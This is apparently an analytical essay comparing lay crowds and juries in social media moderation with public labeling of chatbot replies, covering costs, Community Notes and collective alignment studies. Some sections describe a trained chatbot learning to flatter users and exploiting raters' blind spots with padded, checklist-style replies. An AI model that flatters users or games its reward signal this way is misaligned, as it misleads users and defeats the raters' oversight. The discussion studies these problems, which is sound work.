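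A larger supply of fluent drafts also makes it more important that raters check the facts. Wu and colleagues took notes that contributors had rated helpful and tested them for relevance, accuracy and usefulness. Only 73 percent passed. They conclude that raters often mistake good style for accuracy. The judges in that test were AI models, so some of the failures may be the models' errors. If the finding is right, training an AI writer on past ratings will partly teach it to sound convincing.

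### Replies and reused notes

Ordinary replies correct misleading posts much sooner than notes do. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find replies that dispute a post with reasons or evidence, and ran it on 2.2 million comments under 1,841 misleading posts. The first such reply appeared after a median of 0.1 hours, or about six minutes. Contributors wrote the first note after a median of 9.7 hours, by which time an average of 70 corrective replies had accumulated.

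The model flags attempts to correct the post, whether or not the correction is right. Its scores on a test set of 100 comments imply that about a third of the replies it flagged were not corrections by the human annotators' standard. The average post has more than a thousand comments, so a few false alarms would be enough to make the first "correction" look very early. The six-minute figure is therefore probably too optimistic, although the gap of more than nine hours leaves plenty of room for error. Replies could still warn raters about a post or give them sources, but they don't help a reader who sees only the post.

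Contributors could also save time by not answering the same claim twice. X already shows notes about an image or video on other posts with the same media. Arora and colleagues tested the idea on text, using notes from X and posts on Bluesky. Of 340 claims that had received a helpful note on X in one week of May 2026, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts were published after the note was ready, so a reused note could have appeared on them immediately.

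Their automated system costs about $151 per million posts in AI model fees, far less than any human review. But only 72.6 percent of the matches it proposed were correct, and the rest would have shown readers a note that didn't fit the post. People also found the matches hard to judge, since two annotators initially agreed on only 74 percent of them. A quick human check of each match would cost far less than writing and rating a new note, and would remove many of these errors.

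### What a judgment costs

Allen and colleagues estimated that a crowd of ten could rate an article for about $0.90, based on an average of 35.7 seconds per rater at $0.15 a minute, or $9 an hour. They actually paid slightly more, $1.13 for ten ratings, as each participant received $2.25 for rating 20 articles and answering some other questions.

Aslett and colleagues paid professional fact-checkers $10 per article, about eleven times the estimated cost of using a crowd. In the Facebook experiment, 8 to 12 lay raters agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A crowd of 22 did better and would still have cost just under $2 per article. Crowds are much cheaper, at least when they judge headlines. Raters who read whole articles or search for evidence need more time and more pay.

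Community Notes pays its contributors nothing, but it uses a lot of their time. The notes in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* received 35 million ratings, or about 800 for each note that X displayed. If each rating took as long as one in Allen and colleagues' experiment, each displayed note took about eight hours of work, worth about $70 at $9 an hour. The actual time may be longer or shorter, and ratings that keep out bad notes are useful too. Volunteers bear this labor cost instead of the platform, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite concerns that such a system exploits unpaid work.

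### An illustration with 100,000 items

A deliberating jury costs more because every member spends time on each case. Micek and Solovey gave their jurors six minutes to discuss and vote on a case. The illustration below assumes six jurors, each paid $15 an hour for 15 minutes per case, including time to read the thread and the rules. The other rows use the published figures.

| Method | Cost per item | Cost of 100,000 items |
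|---|---|---|
| Ten crowd raters, about 36 seconds each | $0.90 | $90,000 |
| One professional fact-checker | $10 | $1 million |
| Six jurors, 15 minutes each | $22.50 | $2.25 million |

The jury costs 25 times as much as the crowd, partly because jurors earn more per hour in the illustration. At $9 an hour, the jury would cost $1.35 million, or 15 times as much as the crowd. If jurors earned $15 an hour but needed only six minutes per item, the jury would cost $900,000. At 15 minutes per item, the jurors would work 150,000 hours, or about 75 people working full time for a year.

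A six-person jury also costs more than two fact-checkers. The extra cost is hard to justify for factual claims, where a professional is probably more accurate. It makes more sense for questions such as whether friends may insult each other, which fact-checkers have no special training to answer.

A platform could use the crowd to sort items and send only the contested ones to juries. If juries heard 5 percent of the 100,000 items, the combined bill would be $202,500. If they heard half, it would be about $1.2 million. The savings depend on how many items are borderline. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers were not unanimous on about half of their articles.

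These sums cover only the time people spend judging. Recruitment costs extra, particularly if the platform wants a representative panel or a knowledge test, and juries need spare members because six people must be available at once. A human moderator on $15 an hour would add $375,000 to the cost of the jury, although software can do some of this work. Covering many languages also adds to the cost. Contributors have written Community Notes in 103 languages, and a platform that wants local knowledge must either recruit a panel in each language or translate the posts and risk losing nuance.

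These calculations also leave out care for people who see harmful material. Five of Micek and Solovey's jurors showed signs of moderate distress even though the researchers had removed the worst posts. For 100,000 items, one reviewer per item means 100,000 viewings, ten raters per item means a million, and six jurors per item means 600,000 longer ones. Each person on a lay panel sees less of the material than a professional reviewer would, but many more people are exposed, and most of them have no employer to offer breaks or counseling.

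## How labeling model outputs differs from moderating posts

Moderation studies tested lay panels on items the panels saw, whereas an AI developer collects labels to get good behavior on millions of prompts that no panel will see. Balanced crowds may judge headlines almost as reliably as a fact-checker, and a well-designed jury may seem as legitimate as a panel of experts. But no moderation study tested whether a panel's judgment carries over to a model trained on its labels. On value questions, which lack a benchmark, the developer may not even notice if it doesn't. Someone could therefore accept nearly every favorable result about lay judgment of posts and still doubt that a chatbot trained on lay people's labels will behave sensibly.

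This accurately describes what the moderation studies measured, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore them. The two tasks differ in at least seven ways, and some of those differences make lay panels better suited to model outputs than to posts.

### One label, many replies

If a jury wrongly removes the "greedy pig" comment, the mistake affects a joke between two friends. A bad label on a model output can affect the model's replies to people the labelers have never heard of, and training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the model.

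*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual training rule, which rewards a chatbot for high-scoring replies but penalizes it for moving far from its original behavior. A setting called β determines how much the scores count. If two replies score a and b, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of giving the first rather than the second by e^(β(a−b)).

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem. Before training, the chatbot flatters her half the time and is candid the other half. If labelers choose the flattering reply 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher than the candid one. The trained chatbot then flatters her 60 percent of the time with β at 1, 88 percent with β at 5, and 98 percent with β at 10.

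Random mistakes do less harm in labeling than in moderation. A random mistake about a post harms its author every time, but random mistakes across thousands of labels mostly cancel out. Suppose labelers prefer a flattering reply 60 percent of the time. If half of them clicked at random, that reply would still win 55 percent of the time, and the score gap would shrink without changing direction. A taste that most labelers share does not cancel out, and adding labelers only makes the reward model reflect it more reliably. This can affect what people receive even when nobody has made a mistake. If 60 percent of people sincerely want direct moral advice and 40 percent don't, nearly everyone may end up getting it.

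People who label model outputs have much more influence than people who rule on a single post. This strengthens the case for drawing raters from the whole public. It also weakens the case for any panel whose members think alike, whether lay people or experts, and the averaging that made crowds accurate on headlines is little help here.

### A reply has no author

When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it loses a chance to speak, so EU law requires the platform to give that person reasons and a way to complain. A chatbot's reply is a company's product. Training the chatbot to stop giving that reply doesn't silence a user, so labelers can decide by a bare majority without a hearing.

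This makes lay labeling easier to run, but it removes one of the best arguments for it. Users had a claim to judge posts because they could lose their own posts or accounts under the same rules. Labelers judge a product, and companies normally design products without asking customers to vote. Supporters of lay panels can answer that a chatbot millions of people consult about politics is more like a broadcaster than a kitchen appliance, and that governments already claim a say. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors.

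People notice and complain when their posts disappear, but those who get a slanted reply from a model seldom know that a better one was possible. This difference weakens the case for lay panels as a form of justice, but doesn't affect the case for using them to find out what people consider acceptable.

### Choosing the better reply

A moderator decides whether a post breaks a rule, while a labeler usually decides which of several replies is best, and one of those may be a refusal. Paid reviewers' familiarity with the rulebook matters much less when the question is which reply a person would rather get, so this difference favors lay people.

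A panel labeling model outputs can choose only among the replies it sees. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries. Each prompt came with four replies, three of them chosen to express different values. Someone grieving, for example, might want a reply that draws on religious faith or one that doesn't. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models almost always favored secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

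Even a perfectly representative panel can't express a preference for a reply it isn't shown, which limits what a model can learn from the panel's labels. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time, and one stressing economic and physical security 30 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that four common training methods could not learn preferences for such values from sets like these. When they instead asked a model to write four replies with diverse values at once, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

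Comparing replies also affects what raters notice. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compared replies by AI agents that handle personal information. They judged that a reply left something out mostly when the other reply included it. If both replies omit the same warning, raters probably won't notice the omission.

People may also judge a single reply by different standards than they apply to AI in general. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports word counts showing that 3.6 percent of the reasons people gave for preferring particular replies mentioned tone, compared with 25.5 percent of comments in a survey about what people want from AI. For fairness, the figures were 0.7 and 11.5 percent. The comparison is rough because different people wrote the two sets of comments. But unfairness is hard to see in one reply, since it may show only in how a chatbot treats different users.

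### Private conversations

Jurors can often open a thread and read what came before a reported comment. Conversations with chatbots are mostly private and may be about an illness or a marriage, so a developer can't simply pass them to a panel. It can ask users for consent, which excludes the people with the most to hide, or it can make up prompts. As a compromise, Stray and colleagues adapted their prompts from public Reddit posts.

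A single reply can be harmless even when the conversation as a whole is not. If a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening writes that he loves it, a warm answer may be kind the first time, but by the hundredth evening such answers may be keeping him from seeing his friends. A label on one reply can't capture this, and asking a panel to read a hundred evenings of conversation would be expensive and intrusive.

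Replies from AI agents are harder to label because an agent may take dozens of steps before it replies. The raters in *PrivacyAlign* saw only the two replies in each pair, not the steps behind them or what the agent had stored about the user. They chose the same reply 78.1 percent of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.61. They agreed 75.8 percent of the time on whether a reply left out something the user needed, but kappa was only 0.12, partly because raters marked only 16.5 percent of replies as incomplete, which makes chance agreement high.

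One alternative is to measure how a conversation affects the user. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how a model shifts people's opinions with how Deliberative Polls shifted them on 65 proposals, including those that 393 Americans discussed at Meta's 2023 forum. This method doesn't require anyone to read a transcript, but it only covers questions that a forum has already discussed. Of the seven differences, privacy and length weaken the case for lay panels most, because they leave the panel without the context that made juries attractive.

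### Time to deliberate

Juries are usually too slow for moderation because a correction to a post does little good after the first day, but labels for training data can take weeks. A developer also needs verdicts on only a good sample of replies. At the estimated $22.50 a case, juries of six could judge a thousand contested prompts for $22,500, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. These differences strongly favor lay panels, especially ones that deliberate.

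But somebody has to choose which outputs the panel labels. Meta's researchers released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares it with HH-RLHF, an older collection of people's choices between replies. Among the examples kept for analysis, HH-RLHF's were mostly about factual matters, while Community Alignment had more about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. A panel that sees only factual prompts will have no influence on how the chatbot handles family quarrels.

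### Brigades and blind spots

Volunteers on X choose which Community Notes to rate, so a Telegram channel can try to send its subscribers to vote one down. An AI developer can recruit its own raters, assign them replies at random and hide which model wrote each reply, as Stray and colleagues did. This makes an organized campaign to skew the ratings very difficult and strengthens the case for lay panels.

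The protection disappears if the developer trains on reactions from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a scorer on "love" reactions to chatbot messages. About 0.1 percent of messages got one, so a million messages would yield about a thousand, and a few hundred people acting together could supply a large share of them. The study did little filtering and kept adversarial examples, but it combined this scorer with separate scorers for helpfulness and safety.

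A more serious problem arises even with honest raters. Training changes a model's replies in whatever way raises their score, including ways that raters reward without meaning to. Posts, by contrast, don't usually change in response to a panel's weaknesses, although people who write abuse do learn to use coded words. A reward model that greatly overrates one reply in 100 looks 99 percent reliable on ordinary replies. But if training works like picking the highest-scoring of 100 attempts, the chosen reply will be an overrated one 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

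In *CoVal*, an OpenAI study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored replies against criteria written by the public. They warn that training a model on such a score may produce long, checklist-style replies that satisfy the criteria only superficially. Raters who spend 36 seconds on an item are especially likely to miss this, which weakens the case for quick crowd ratings. A jury has a better chance of catching it, because one member can point out the padding to the rest. Experts have blind spots too, and any kind of panel would need to keep judging new replies as training changes them.

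### Leaving disputed cases out

When Community Notes raters can't agree, X shows no note, and the disagreement can stay unresolved. Developers can likewise drop replies on which labelers disagree, which gives them cleaner data. But users will still ask about contested topics such as abortion, and the chatbot will answer based on what it learned from other training data.

A chatbot without guidance on disputed questions still takes sides, at least as users see it. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of replies from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents saw this lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the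 lean. The study did not test whether missing labels caused the lean, which could also come from the text the models learned from.

Hitzig and colleagues' data show how disagreement can be lost when a dataset is cleaned. Participants wrote criteria for a reply about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion asked the chatbot to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another asked it to explain the relevant Islamic context. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues published a full list of criteria and a short list of up to four highly rated, compatible ones. Neither of these two criteria made the short list, so a developer who trained on the short lists would have no guidance on whether to discuss religion, the point on which participants disagreed.

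This difference strengthens the case for lay panels, provided the developer preserves the panelists' disagreement. It could record the share of votes for each reply, or train the chatbot to set out both views. If it keeps only the items everyone agrees on, it gains little from asking a diverse panel.

### Jury Learning: choosing whose labels count

A developer that keeps disputed items still has to decide whose judgment the model should follow. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested how much that choice matters, using a system that predicts how a chosen mix of jurors would vote on a comment. The system connects moderation directly to model training, because people's judgments of posts become the labels that train a classifier. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Two annotators rating the same comment disagreed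 35.9 percent of the time about whether it was toxic.

Ordinary training combines annotators' ratings into one label per comment, which usually reflects the largest group's view. Gordon and colleagues instead predicted each annotator's rating. They combined a language model that reads the comment with the kind of software that recommends films, which learns from a person's past ratings and those of similar people. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

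The researchers asked 18 volunteer moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design a jury of 12 for an imaginary platform. They could analyze 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data, where 74 percent of annotators were White. Each comment received the median verdict of 100 simulated juries. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Annotators had disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about comments whose verdicts changed and 37.2 percent of the time about the rest, so the changes tended to affect more contested comments.

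The 13.6 percent of verdicts that changed (14 percent in the paper's summary) probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors. The comparison changed the software as well as the jurors, and the new software was more accurate even with the same jurors (an average error of 0.27 against 0.41 for groups of ten), so some verdicts would have changed under any jury. Running the new system with both the original mix of jurors and the moderators' mix would have isolated the effect.

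The study by Gordon and colleagues suggests that the choice of labelers matters a good deal on contested items, and that a developer can revisit this choice without collecting new labels. But it tested only a classifier that judges comments, not a chatbot that writes replies. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use such a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object to it.

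### When the public rated real replies

Several projects have asked members of the public to judge actual model outputs, whereas participants in Meta's Community Forums judged general proposals. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI used prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and had a model write three of the four replies to represent different opinions.

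To compare the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies using that document. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, but they could still have disagreed with one another a good deal. OpenAI also concedes that the model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the match may come from that training rather than from the document.

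The gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An AI model proposed some changes to address them, and a researcher who had read the responses proposed others. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news item, mentions new guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

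The immediate result was a revised document, not a retrained chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further by training a model, though on principles its participants contributed rather than on their ratings of replies. The researchers found this model less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and about equally capable. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing.

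Hitzig and colleagues used the same participants to find out why people prefer one reply to another. Participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid) to 10 (do) and could add their own. After cleaning, this gave about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In a second study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. This was also true of 297 newcomers who had not written any of the criteria. The criteria ordered about 75 percent of pairs the same way as the whole group's combined ranking. They predict a group's preferences better than those of any one member, as one would expect if people want different things.

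| Project | Raters | Replies | Main finding on agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | four per prompt, 5 to 20 prompts each | 80% agreement with a model applying OpenAI's rules | some changes to the rules |
| Hitzig and colleagues, 2026 | 982 people in the second study | three per prompt, 140 prompts | public criteria predicted about 60% of individual choices | public dataset for testing models |
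| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 15,000 people in five countries | four per prompt, 60 prompts | wide differences within every country | a new way to generate replies, and a public dataset |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | 7,434 Americans | 1,600 replies on 20 political issues | on every issue, some reply scored above 0.60 out of 1 with both sides | public dataset |

Participants in this survey gave OpenAI useful information about what they wanted, but they had no power to make the company act. OpenAI chose the prompts, supplied the replies and decided which proposals to adopt, much as Weibo chose which cases its juries saw. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback of this kind as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, which seems too strong for this survey.

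### One reply, three procedures

Procedure can matter as much as the choice of raters. A user might ask a chatbot whether her city should move money from the police to social services. The chatbot could argue for the idea, argue against it, or give a balanced reply with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence on the trade-offs.

Stray and colleagues tested these three kinds of reply on 20 issues. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one reply and rated how much they approved of it, and the researchers converted the rating to a score from 0 to 1. The first two columns of figures show averages over all 20 issues, used here in place of results for the police question. The other columns show what would happen if 55 percent of raters were on the liberal side.

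| Reply | Liberal side's approval | Conservative side's approval | Crowd average | Chance of winning a silent vote of seven | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 61% | 0.11 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 39% | 0.11 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0% | 0.185 |

If a crowd rates the replies and the developer averages the ratings, the balanced reply scores highest. Each side rates it almost as high as a reply that agrees with them, and far higher than one that doesn't. The liberal reply would score higher only if more than about 78 percent of the raters were liberal.

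But developers usually ask labelers to choose between two replies, and a choice doesn't record how strongly the labeler feels. If everyone picks the reply that their side likes better on average, 55 percent choose the liberal reply over the balanced one. Training can then exaggerate that small majority. With β at 10, a chatbot that first gave the two replies equally often would give the liberal one 88 percent of the time after training. The same people with the same opinions produce a partisan chatbot because the developer asked them to compare replies instead of rating them.

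A jury of seven drawn from this crowd does no better if its members vote for their favorite reply without discussing it. The balanced reply is everyone's second choice, so it gets no votes, and the verdict depends on which side has more jurors.

Discussion might help if the jurors have to agree on one reply for users on both sides. It might also change how they judge the replies. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), participants judged street scenes rather than chatbots, but after talking in small groups they sometimes reinterpreted the criteria, noticed different details and revised their ratings. A juror might point out, for example, that the user is preparing for a debate and needs the best case for one side, which would make the balanced reply the wrong one. An average of ratings would not convey that reason. But a majority of five could also outvote the other two, so the developer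 should keep the votes and the reasons as well as the verdict.

The bridging scores come from the formula behind Community Notes, without its penalty, with the overall mean set to 0.5 and the two sides at +1 and −1. The balanced reply ranks first, and would still do so if 90 percent of raters were liberal, because the formula attributes one-sided approval to the reply's position. Its score of 0.185 is far below the 0.40 that X requires to show a note. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to say something, so a developer would have to use the ranking and ignore the threshold.

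Stray and colleagues used a similar rule. They first discarded any reply if another had higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the rest, they chose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The balanced reply won on 60 percent of the issues, and the next best won on 15 percent. They defined the sides separately for each issue, which avoids a weakness of X's single scale. Opinions on labor unions and the death penalty, for example, barely followed the general divide between liberals and conservatives.

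On some issues, the balanced reply did worse than one that took the participant's side. Approval was 26 percent lower among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent lower among liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disliked seeing the other side's case at all. The participants were all American, and each judged only four replies to other people's questions. Users might feel differently about a chatbot that answered their own questions this way every day.
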